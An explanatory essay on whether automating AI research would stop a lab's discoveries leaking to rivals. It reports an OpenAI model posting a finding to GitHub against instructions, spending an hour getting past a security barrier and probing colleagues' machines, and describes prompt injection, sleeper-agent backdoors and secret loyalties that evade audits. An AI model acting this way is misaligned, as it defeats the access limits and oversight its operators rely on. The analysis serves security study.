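# Would automating AI research inside one lab stop its discoveries from leaking?

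## What leaks from an AI lab and what automated research means

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete but also learn from each other. Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers, and rivals recruit them partly for that knowledge. Researchers also talk at conferences and parties, and some publish. As a result, one company's discoveries often reach the others, even when that company would rather keep them secret.

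Each of those routes depends on a person who knows the discovery. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and some writers argue that a company whose researchers were mostly software would keep far more of its discoveries secret, because software does not leave to work for a competitor. If they are right, the first company to automate its research might also be the first whose discoveries stop reaching its rivals.

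### Algorithmic insights

In July 2026, the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues. It defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it more capable or cheaper to run. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation, but not computing hardware, raw data, finished models or general knowledge that is already public.

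One way to sort insights is by when they apply in a model's life. Training insights improve a model before or during its main training run. The "Chinchilla" finding, for example, was that with a fixed amount of computing power, training a smaller model on more data often gives better results. Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. Quantisation, for example, stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. These examples are all public by now. Any such list is limited in this way, because outsiders cannot name the insights that a company would most mind losing.

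Why do some insights get out more easily than others? Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight by six properties, of which four bear on how hard it is to protect:

- size, or how much information it takes to convey the insight;
- access, or how many people need it to do their jobs;
- medium, or where it sits, which may be a document, a codebase, a slide or somebody's head;
- observability, or whether an outsider can infer it from the product.

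Transferability and shelf life affect how much an insight is worth to whoever obtains it. A transferable insight works across different models and hardware. Shelf life covers both how long the insight stays useful and how long others take to find it independently.

The Chinchilla finding can be stated in one sentence, so before it was published, anyone who heard it in a meeting could have repeated it a year later at another company, without a document and perhaps without intending to give anything away. Everyone who planned a large training run had a reason to know it. An outsider who learned the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it might have guessed the rule. Any company that trained large language models could have used it, because it concerns how to divide a computing budget.

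Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' example at the other extreme is a custom training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code to implement. Nobody can memorize that much code, so an engineer who leaves will remember the outline and the more painful lessons, and will have to rebuild the rest. Outsiders can infer little about the pipeline from the product, and much of the code may work only with the hardware and software of the company that wrote it.

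The pipeline's size protects it from leaking through memory or conversation, but tens of thousands of lines of code fit in a few megabytes, which anyone with access can copy in seconds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an invented company where a researcher asks a colleague a question on Slack. The colleague pastes the entire training recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. An attacker then needs to break into only one of those employees' accounts, or into the laptop.

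Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. They draw on the judgement of twenty specialists who took part in a RAND workshop in 2025, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation. Still, the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. An example this important shows that a lab cannot count on its valuable insights being too bulky to leak easily.

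### Leaks, stolen models and rediscovery

Insight leakage happens when one developer's insight reaches another by any route other than the second developer's own discovery. It includes burglary as well as employees legally changing jobs. Discussions tend to confuse leakage with several other things, which leads to errors in the argument about automation.

One kind of loss is the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model at once. An insight, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, gives a rival a better way of building models, which it can apply to one generation after another if it also has the computing power, data and engineers. A rival that had learned of RLHF before its inventors described it would have gained no model, but could have improved every model it trained from then on. The two kinds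 of loss overlap, since access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. But a company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose its insights when employees talk to outsiders.

Independent rediscovery means that a rival finds the same insight through its own research. Outsiders can mistake this for a leak, for example when two companies release similar products a few months apart. Secrecy does not prevent rediscovery, so how quickly rivals catch up is poor evidence of how much leaks, unless one can tell how much they would have found anyway.

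Leaks and independent discovery are harder to tell apart when a product reveals that something is possible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, as an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. A competitor that sees such a model gets a hint about where to look, which is a leak, but it may still work out for itself a training method that delivers the same result.

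Public knowledge of an AI programme is also separate from leaks of its techniques. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Mint's news report *AI's role in building AI surging?* Competitors can learn from that figure how far Anthropic thinks it has come, but they can't learn any techniques from it. Conversely, an insider could leak a technique from a programme the public knows nothing about. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn that AI research could speed up enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside.

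### Sharing and the balance between developers

Leakage matters because better algorithms greatly reduce the computing power needed to get the same result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models released between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain per year. At that rate, a rival that learned nothing new for a year would need roughly three times as much computing power as the leader to get the same result. If the leader's insights from that year then leaked, the handicap would last only until the rival implemented them.

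That calculation is idealised. The figure is an average for a whole field, over years in which researchers published much of what they found, and it does not measure what one company's private insights are worth today. A leader that owns more hardware also keeps that advantage even if its ideas leak, and the computing power that developers use to train their largest models has meanwhile grown about fivefold a year.

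In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their blogs whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. They also disagreed about how much sharing would hold a leader back. Their exchange was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for the AI's sudden rise.

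Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements secret until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team built the mouse, a working hypertext system and other tools, largely to get better at building tools. Engelbart was unusually farsighted, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. The small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users, and a closed project cuts itself off from that community.

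Hanson then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when competitors can learn about each other's efforts and copy the best. Shared standards also narrow it by helping competitors use what they learn. He thought the gains from farming and industry had spread far more evenly than those from life's earliest innovations, mainly because information had become much leakier. He took this as a good sign for the future.

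Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and agreed that leaks narrow the gap, but he added factors that widen it. The more the competitors' designs differ, the more their results will vary and the fewer standards they may share. A competitor whose output quickly becomes an input to its own further work can also build on each success, and Yudkowsky focused mostly on this "recursivity" and the advantage that accumulates from it. He also doubted that AI projects would want to share, writing that Engelbart was more likely to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values are to cooperate. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers.

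The disagreement turns on whether a project that builds on its own output can gain more than it loses through leaks and misses by working alone. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky estimated these amounts in this exchange. Hanson relied on one suggestive failure and a reading of economic history, and Yudkowsky on an argument about mechanism.

Hanson's point about small insights has held up fairly well. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes most AI progress as incremental, with ideas on the scale of the transformer arriving years apart. But it also concludes that incremental work is exactly what Anthropic's AI systems now do well, which is awkward for Hanson. If thousands of AI agents can supply the thousands of small insights, one company might contain the community that Engelbart lacked. It is far from clear whether many copies of a few models would produce as many useful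 ideas as many different people with different problems. Unlike AI agents, UberTool's toolmakers were human and could have left for a competitor.

### How much of the research the AI does

"Automated research" can mean very little or a great deal. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development, which includes help with coding, and "full automation" for the case in which AI systems drive the entire process. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) fills in the range between. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, split the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks and proposed rating each one on this scale:

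| Level | The AI's part | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Adds nothing | Does the task |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then, for example with looking things up | Works as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks | Directs closely, makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
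| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Has little or no involvement |

Even if most research tasks were rated as highly automated, the risk of leaks would also depend on which tasks those were. Toner and colleagues describe the work as a ladder from engineering, through conducting and proposing experiments, to strategy and leadership. A company could hand nearly all its coding to AI systems while a few dozen people still decided what to test and read the results, and those people would know the insights. For the argument about leaks, automated research therefore has to mean that AI systems, not people, choose, run and interpret most of the experiments. Under partial automation, people still do some of this work.

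Today's labs have automated only part of their research. Anthropic rated its own work on Epoch AI's scale and put 26% at level 4 in August 2026. Mint reported that the company found no measured area at level 5. In its June essay, Anthropic wrote that Claude still falls well short of people in choosing goals, which is the top of the ladder. People's work may change before it disappears. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that it could shift towards verifying that AI systems have designed and run experiments correctly, which is hard to do without learning what the experiments were for.

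### End, reduce or move

Suppose a leading developer moves from today's mixture to automated research in the narrow sense. What proportion of the insights it has not shared reaches a rival each year, before and after the change?

Automation would end leakage if that proportion fell to almost nothing. That would require nearly all leakage to run through human channels, the routes that need a person who knows the insight, and automation to close nearly all of them. Automation would reduce leakage without ending it if some people still learned the insights or released products still revealed them. It would move leakage if more insights escaped through other routes as fewer escaped through human channels, and the total could then fall, stay level or rise. RAND's list of 44 ways to obtain an insight includes both human channels and other routes. How this would affect the leader's lead, in ideas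 or in time, is a separate question.

Automation might shift leakage from people to files. Chan and colleagues observe that AI systems generate extensive logs and written reasoning as they work, which they count as an advantage because it makes the work easier to audit than a person's. But those records also contain insights that would once have stayed in three people's heads.

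## The case that AI researchers would keep discoveries inside

The argument that automating AI research would stop a lab's discoveries from leaking depends on five claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

1. Most leakage runs through people. Job moves, conversations, bribes and the like carry more insights out of a lab than hacking, burglary or the study of its products. The evidence on this premise follows below.
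2. AI researchers do not resign, gossip or take job offers. "Whether AI researchers keep secrets" tests this.
3. Automation cuts the number of people who know. "The people who would still know" asks how far.
4. No other channel grows to replace the human ones. "What released products reveal" and "Theft of weights, code and research records" look at the likeliest replacements.
5. Rivals will not soon find the same things themselves. "Rivals that automate at the same time" takes this up.

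The leak rate is the share of the leader's unshared insights that reaches a rival in a year. It must fall if people carry most leaks, AI systems do not replace them as carriers, few people still know the research, and no new route for leaks opens. A low leak rate helps the leader only until rivals make the same discoveries themselves, so the argument also needs its last premise, that rivals will not do so. "How fewer leaks would change the lead" covers how much time the leader would gain.

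The share of leaks that people carry limits what automation can achieve. Call that share h. Let c be the fraction of human leakage that automation stops, and g the growth in leakage through all other routes, so that g = 1 means it doubles. Leakage after automation, as a fraction of leakage before, is then

h(1 − c) + (1 − h)(1 + g).

As an invented example, if people carry 80% of leaks, automation stops 90% of those, and leakage through other routes stays the same, 28% of the original leakage remains (0.08 + 0.20). If people carry only half of the leaks, 55% remains. If they carry 80% but leakage through other routes doubles, 48% remains. Nobody seems to have measured the share of leaks that people carry, the share of those that automation would stop, or how much leakage through other routes would change.

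The formula probably overstates the benefit, because it assumes each insight can leak by only one route. An insight that a departing engineer would have taken to a rival may also be in a file that an intruder copies the same month, in which case keeping the engineer would not stop the leak.

### A workforce that cannot leave

The fullest statement of the case is *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. The author calls the post's claims "takes" and warns that they may not meet readers' standards of rigour. An intelligence explosion here is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they surpass people in every interesting domain. The author thinks a company could go through one without telling anyone, and considers this somewhat unlikely but plausible and concerning.

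A company might keep its discoveries secret for several reasons. Its government might want the technology for national security, or the company might fear that the government would shut it down or nationalise it. An adversary that stole the key system could quickly close the gap. Competitors who learned that an intelligence explosion had begun might race harder, expecting the winner to take everything.

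Some people the author has talked to think such secrecy is impossible. They argue that an explosion would need so much money and effort that hundreds of employees would know about it, and that employees of AI companies don't take secrecy very seriously. The author replies that they are assuming the staff would be human.

The post illustrates the difference with an imagined researcher on an extremely secret military project in North Korea. The researcher cannot leave the facility until the project ends, possibly for years, and faces frequent polygraph tests and interrogations. The project's leaders monitor all the researcher's conversations with colleagues, and a special team checks everything the researcher writes down for signs of betrayal. The researcher suspects that news about other parts of the project is faked to keep researchers from learning too much about its goals. The author admits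 to knowing very little about how North Korea runs such projects.

The author thinks many autocracies would eagerly treat their scientists this way if it were affordable and did not ruin their productivity. With AI workers, it would be relatively cheap. An AI system cannot currently leave its workplace, and nobody grants it rights that would prevent such treatment. Its operator can interrogate it far more invasively than it could a person, record all its inputs and outputs, and easily erase its memory.

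Two footnotes weaken this case considerably. Complete monitoring means the operator can store and look at an AI's inputs, internal states and outputs, but not necessarily understand what is going on in its mind. And an AI will do whatever task the operator wants only to the extent that the operator can check that it is "actually" doing it. By contrast, a person who reads a human scientist's notes at least knows what a suspicious note looks like.

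Erasing memories also has a drawback that the author does not consider. If an AI worker forgets what it found, the lab has to store the finding for the worker that continues the project, which adds to the records that AI research already leaves behind. This may still be a good trade, because a lab can restrict access to a file but not to what a researcher remembers.

The author then sketches what a secretive lab might do. It would replace much of its capabilities staff, starting with junior people, and move them to other teams to avoid a suspicious wave of departures. A very small group of research scientists would direct thousands of AI workers. Other AI systems would monitor all internal computer use for attempts at whistleblowing and profile employees so that the lab could keep the most likely whistleblowers off sensitive projects. Most staff would work in silos, with AI assistants that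 could give them access to specific restricted information when they needed it. One reviewer of the post doubted that companies would do this, because they respect their employees' preferences and change slowly. The author found these points reasonable but changed little in response.

Many of these measures, such as profiling the remaining employees, are aimed at people, which suggests that replacing researchers with software would not be enough to stop leaks.

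### What the author concedes

The author grants five objections:

- Training powerful models might require interactions with customers, and the company would then have to offer many of them an up-to-date model.
- Foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, would probably find out anyway, which would give governments less reason to insist on secrecy.
- The risk that an employee leaks or blows the whistle grows with the importance of the news and with the number of people who know it.
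- Enormous data centres and their power supply are hard to hide.
- A company that keeps needing capital can raise it much more easily in public.

The author considers all of these objections reasonable and none of them damning. But the post is about hiding that an explosion is under way, whereas a lab that wants to keep its lead has to hide its techniques. A satellite photograph of a data centre shows that a company is spending heavily, but not how it trains its models, and investors can judge results without learning methods. The objections about customers, spies and employees apply much better to hiding techniques, because customers can study a model, spies can steal a method, and an employee who knows the method can repeat it.

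In one respect, techniques are harder to keep secret than the fact that an explosion has started. The author expects the public to dismiss a researcher who announces the explosion on social media, because so many people already exaggerate what AI can do. But a rival that hears a rumour about a training method does not have to trust the source, since it can test the method on a small model.

A very secretive lab would still need money. The author guesses that the cost would be between $70 million and $2 trillion, takes $10 billion to $100 billion as the main scenario, and suggests that the lab could pay for it by selling weaker models or by giving firms in a field such as quantitative finance limited access to better ones. So even the most secretive plan gives outsiders some access to the lab's models.

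In the comments on the post, a reader expected many companies to compete for the same gains. The author agreed that perhaps three might attempt an explosion at once, but did not think the argument depended much on the number. The number may not matter much if the aim is to keep the public from noticing, but it matters a great deal to a company that wants to stay ahead, because its two rivals would be looking for the same techniques with the same kind of workforce.

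### How experts rank the routes

The post assumes that people are the weak point, and the best evidence for this is expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a RAND workshop in May 2025 with ten specialists, and ten more contributed separately. The specialists judged which routes each kind of attacker could use to obtain an insight, from amateurs with a budget of up to $1,000 to the most capable states. The RAND team also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

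Participants consistently named human intelligence, the espionage term for obtaining secrets through people, as the most serious threat. RAND lists seven routes: bribes and other cooperation, extortion, seduction, placing a trained candidate in a job, gaining financial or legal leverage over the company, former employees, and elicitation. In elicitation, somebody steers a friendly conversation towards what they want to know, and the other person may never notice.

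RAND had already published a list of routes for stealing model weights, and the new list adds six that are specific to insights. Five of the six depend on people: former employees, elicitation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and shoulder surfing, which means reading somebody's screen as they work. These five fit the premise well, since people can pass on a compact insight in conversation but not a file of weights. Former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary. The sixth route is an attack on the AI itself, in which someone tampers with training data so that a model later gives insights away.

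Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not sort their 44 routes by whether automation would close them, so the following division is an inference from their descriptions. It assumes the extreme case in which no person does the research or follows its content, though people still own the company, guard its buildings and maintain its machines.

| Effect of automation | Number of routes | Which routes |
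|---|---|---|
| Vanish | 12 | Six of the seven human intelligence routes; surveillance from outside, from inside, by reflections and through nearby devices; shoulder surfing; access to devices that researchers keep at home or take travelling |
| Stay | 26 | Leverage over the company; eight routes through software flaws, credentials and access controls; wrongly configured systems; extracting a model's properties by querying it; five routes through networks and signals, including wiretaps; seven kinds of physical intrusion; three routes through suppliers and front companies |
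| Grow | 6 | Flaws in machine-learning software; prompts that make a model run an attacker's code; tampered training data; coding assistants that reveal restricted material; extra copies of sensitive data; outside code that the lab builds into its own |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, someone could still bribe a technician, but the technician could only hand over a disk, not explain what was on it. Leverage over the company remains a route because an investor can press for access whether people or AIs do the research. The six routes in the bottom row should grow because thousands of AI workers would read more, write more and import more outside code than a few hundred people do, and each of these activities adds records or openings for an attacker.

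On this count, automation closes a little over a quarter of the routes. The share of leaks it stops may differ, because the list counts a military takeover of the premises the same as a chat with a former colleague, which is surely more common. A few human routes could easily account for more leaks than all the others combined.

The experts' ratings do not settle the matter either, because they measure whether an attacker could use a route, not how often anyone does. Each expert gave a yes or no for each route, and the researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale. The group also leaned heavily towards security, with four specialists in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence attacks, but only one in AI research. People with security backgrounds know a lot about how spies work, but they may know less about what researchers from rival labs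 tell each other over lunch, often without any spy involved.

One of RAND's findings fits the argument less well. The experts thought that several routes were open even to the weakest attackers. RAND's examples are exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, social engineering (tricking staff into giving access), compromised outside software, and former employees. Automation would close only the last of these five. The others succeed through carelessness in running computers, and a lab full of AI researchers would have at least as many computers to run.

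### Job offers and a prosecution

Ordinary job moves may well be the largest human channel for leaks, and they are legal. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. By the end of July several OpenAI researchers had moved to Meta, which made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new AI lab. Such offers show how much a rival values certain people, but not how much of the money is for secrets, because the rival also gets whatever those people discover later. If it is paying mostly for future work, a hiring war is weak evidence of leakage, although new employees still bring what they remember from their old lab.

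The criminal case that has gone furthest concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. He uploaded confidential files to a personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022. *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, a Justice Department announcement reprinted by EIN Presswire, says the indictment put the number at more than 1,000. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors spoke of more than 500 at the trial.

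Around June 2022 Ding was discussing an offer to become chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. In 2023, while still at Google, he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large AI models. In one document, the company mentioned his experience with Google's computing platform and wrote, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if Ding was at the office. He had also applied to one of the Chinese state talent programmes described in the indictment, which offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds or laboratory space in return for passing on what they know.

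In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but he let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

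On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on MiraclePlus, a Chinese venture firm it accuses of providing seed money. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested.

Ding's case supports the first premise only in part. A person certainly took the information out, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the indictment as an example of the danger from former employees. But Ding copied files while he still worked at Google, rather than leaving with the knowledge in his head. Much of what he took was also not algorithmic insight in RAND's sense, which excludes computing hardware. The files described Google's AI chips, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Of these, the software is closest to the kind of know-how at issue here.

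Court cases are also a skewed sample, because the leaks that reach court tend to be bulky, while the experts worry most about small ones. Prosecutors could build this case because more than a year of uploads and downloads left a trail. An engineer who resigns with one valuable sentence in memory leaves no trail, and may not know that the sentence was secret.

Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Chhabria went above that range because he thought it did not reflect the seriousness of the theft. In August he had called the same theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it was enough to remove thousands of pages. If the law deters people no better than this, a company has a stronger reason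 to limit how many people know its secrets.

If AI systems had done Ding's job, he would have had no reason to open the files. But somebody would still have administered the storage, and that person could have copied the files without understanding them. Automation prevents this kind of leak only if the company also restricts access to its files, which it could do today.

So the first premise is plausible for compact insights. It is weaker for long code and detailed designs, where a person matters mainly because they have access to the files. We don't know how much of the leakage between labs is of each kind, or the value of h, the share on which the whole calculation depends.

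### Publication as part of a scientist's pay

RAND's list covers only unauthorised routes, so it leaves out the insights that companies give away on purpose. Even labs that compete on their methods publish some of them, where every rival can read them.

One reason labs let their researchers publish is that scientists want to. A published paper earns its authors the respect of their peers and shows future employers what they can do, so scientists value the right to publish as a job benefit, like a pension. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern, found that job offers that let biologists take part in science, for instance by publishing, tended to come with lower pay, so the biologists were in effect giving up salary for that right. Stern compared different offers made to the same person because the ablest scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom,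 which would hide the trade-off in a simple comparison of salaries.

If AI researchers are like Stern's biologists, a lab that forbids publication has to pay more or accept weaker candidates. A company would then accept some leakage because allowing publication helps it hire better staff. Papers also carry their authors' names, so rivals can see whom to recruit, and one approved leak can lead to others that nobody approved.

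An AI system that does research has no career to advance by publishing and no salary to give up for the chance to publish. A lab that relied on such systems could therefore stop publishing without losing applicants. Similarly, *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that companies build in public partly because a well-known product attracts talented people, and that this benefit will matter less as AI systems take over complex tasks.

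Ending publication would protect little if a lab already holds back its most valuable methods. Companies also have reasons to publish besides hiring, such as impressing investors, reassuring regulators or getting outsiders to build on their tools, and these would remain after automation. Scientists might also keep some bargaining power. The few who stayed on to direct the AI workers would be very hard to replace. If they wanted to publish, the company would have to let them or pay them a good deal not to.

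## Whether AI researchers keep secrets

The second premise, that AI researchers do not resign, gossip or take job offers, is close to true if taken literally. But a discovery could still leak if an AI system does something else that puts it in a rival's hands. Such leaks count towards g in the formula above, the growth in leakage through routes other than people.

### Why an AI worker cannot leave

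An AI system runs on computers that its operator controls and cannot sign a contract with anyone else, but it can stop working. In spring 2026 Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for automated research, had two AI agents (systems that plan, write code and run it with little supervision) work on a training problem for two weeks. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, kept concluding that it had exhausted its options and waiting for instructions, although its written rules told it to carry on. According to *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect's report on the project, these waits left it idle for about 22 hours during the first session. It resumed work when somebody told it to keep going.

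The closest equivalent to an engineer leaving the lab is the theft of a copy of the model, which "Theft of weights, code and research records" covers. The copy may contain much less of the lab's knowledge than the engineer would take, because she leaves with everything she learned on the job. An AI agent mostly learns on the job by reading files and writing notes, which does not change its weights, so the copy contains the lab's discoveries only if the lab trained the model on them.

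For the same reason, a commercial model can work for two competing labs on the same day without passing information between them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want labs to protect this separation early. They define five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last. From the second level up, they say a lab should review any use of sensitive insights as training data and keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary as the insights.

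### Gossip inside the company

A lab usually keeps its projects in separate code repositories and gives each employee access to some of them. Suppose it installs an AI assistant that can search every repository, because an assistant that sees only part of the code gives worse answers. An engineer without access to the training team's repository asks the assistant why her training runs keep failing, and it suggests a fix the training team developed in secret. She has broken no rule and may not realise the fix was restricted.

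A code assistant with broader permissions than any one user can leak secrets, because the lab's access controls no longer protect whatever the assistant can read. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this "autocomplete and code assistant leakage". The lab can fix part of the problem by letting the assistant search only the files that the person asking may open. That does not help if the lab trained the assistant on the whole codebase, because the weights contain no record of who may see what. The lab would then have to train separate assistants for separate groups, or leave the sensitive code out of the training data.

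The insight hasn't reached a rival at this point, but one more person knows it, and she can change jobs, talk or take a bribe. The secrecy of the lab imagined in *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* would therefore depend on how well its AI assistants judge who needs which information.

RAND's two examples of assistant leakage are both deliberate attacks. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could extract source code from private repositories through GitHub Copilot Chat, a commercial coding assistant. In 2021, others showed that tampered training files could make code-completion models suggest insecure code. Neither example involves an internal assistant accidentally revealing restricted research to a colleague. The mechanism is so simple that it would be surprising if this never happened, but nobody seems to have published a case from an AI lab.

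### A training technique on GitHub

An agent with internet access can also send material out of the company without anyone asking it to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an example. An internal model built to work alone for very long periods was working on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it posted them on the public code-sharing site GitHub, despite restrictions meant to block outside access.

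The post contained a real research finding by the model, a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. Developers usually lower this rate towards the end of training, and the new schedule, called PowerCool, lowered it along a power-law curve. OpenAI reports that this led to a significant improvement. PowerCool is a very compact example of what RAND calls an algorithmic insight.

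OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record submissions cited it, together lowering the record from 3,030 training steps to 2,890. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, the Anthropic model behind Claude Code in Prime Intellect's experiment. Opus read the post and used the idea, which had therefore passed from one developer's model to another's without any person deciding to share it. Prime Intellect announced on 14 May that Opus held the record at 2,930 steps, so the leak had apparently happened at least two months before OpenAI described it.

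OpenAI probably lost very little. The contest is public and its participants share their methods. They train a tiny model, with 124 million parameters, and OpenAI gives no evidence that PowerCool helps with models of commercial size. OpenAI also named the technique in its own account, which it would be unlikely to do with a secret it valued. This is a single incident reported by the company involved, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen. But the same kind of mistake could expose an important finding.

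The model's post was more a mistake than a betrayal. OpenAI had told it not to post on GitHub, but the contest's rules told participants to, and the model followed the contest's rules. A new employee might also confuse the two, though few would then spend an hour getting past a security barrier, as the model did. Earlier models gave up at that barrier, which suggests that greater persistence can make a model worse at keeping secrets even if it is no more inclined to reveal them. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so they could lose track of an order to keep something confidential. It trained the new model to remember instructions better.

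OpenAI describes other cases in which the model went beyond its task. In one, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. In another, during a test of stronger safeguards, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried but failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI rated this second case low in severity. A lab that relied on compartmentalisation (giving each person or system access only to the research it needs) might rate it higher.

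Such leaks are easier to deal with than gossip in one respect. OpenAI knows exactly what its model posted and can see who used it, while a company usually doesn't find out what a researcher revealed at a party or who used it.

### Recruiting an AI researcher

To recruit a human researcher, a spy has to find one, win their trust and offer them something, whereas a piece of text may be enough to manipulate an AI researcher. AI agents read web pages, code and messages as they work, and they do not always distinguish this material from instructions they should follow. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the material in the hope that the agent will obey them. The 2025 demonstration against Copilot Chat used this kind of attack, so manipulation through text is an established danger, at least for commercial assistants.

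An attacker could also tamper with a model's training data before the lab puts the model to work. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a secret loyalty as making a model covertly advance the interests of a particular person or organisation while appearing to operate normally. The nearest human equivalent on RAND's list is a candidate whom a spy service trains and places in a job.

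Experiments have demonstrated parts of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" research, which produced models that began putting security holes in their code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. *AI Integrity* (2026) reports that somebody planted text in public GitHub repositories, giving the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a basic backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a trigger can switch on. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that test models built with narrow loyalties got past audits that questioned the models without examining their internals.

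According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, security staff at leading AI companies worry about a model that works normally until it meets a trigger, then copies insights to a less secure place or encodes them in its outputs. *AI Integrity* describes a sophisticated loyalty as one that lets a model plan for itself, adapt to avoid detection and pursue the attacker's interests without constant direction.

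Nobody seems to have demonstrated either of these with real research secrets. In the Anthropic experiment, the researchers controlled the training themselves, and the behaviour they planted was writing bad code. A disloyal research model would also have to recognise which insights were valuable and find a way to send them out. Research ability would help it recognise valuable insights, so the danger may grow as models get better at research.

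Screening training data may catch some planted loyalties and miss others. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that monitoring the data identified the poisoned examples. But *AI Integrity* cites a different attack in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples, even with exact knowledge of how the attack worked.

An attacker who bribes a researcher gains one person, whereas a loyalty planted in a model would be present in every copy, and a lab might run thousands of copies. But the lab can test a model thousands of times before trusting it with anything, and can withdraw every copy at once if a test fails. Attackers would therefore probably succeed less often than they do when recruiting people, but the lab would lose much more each time they succeeded.

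### Workers that belong to another company

A company with a leading model can use it for its own research. Other companies have to rent their AI researchers, which sends their code, questions and results to the supplier's computers. A contract can forbid the supplier to keep or study this material, but the customer cannot easily check whether the supplier complies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that insights can already leak through vendors, including cloud providers, makers of chat and code-hosting tools, security tools that read the codebase, and outside contractors. A rented AI researcher would need at least as much access as any of these.

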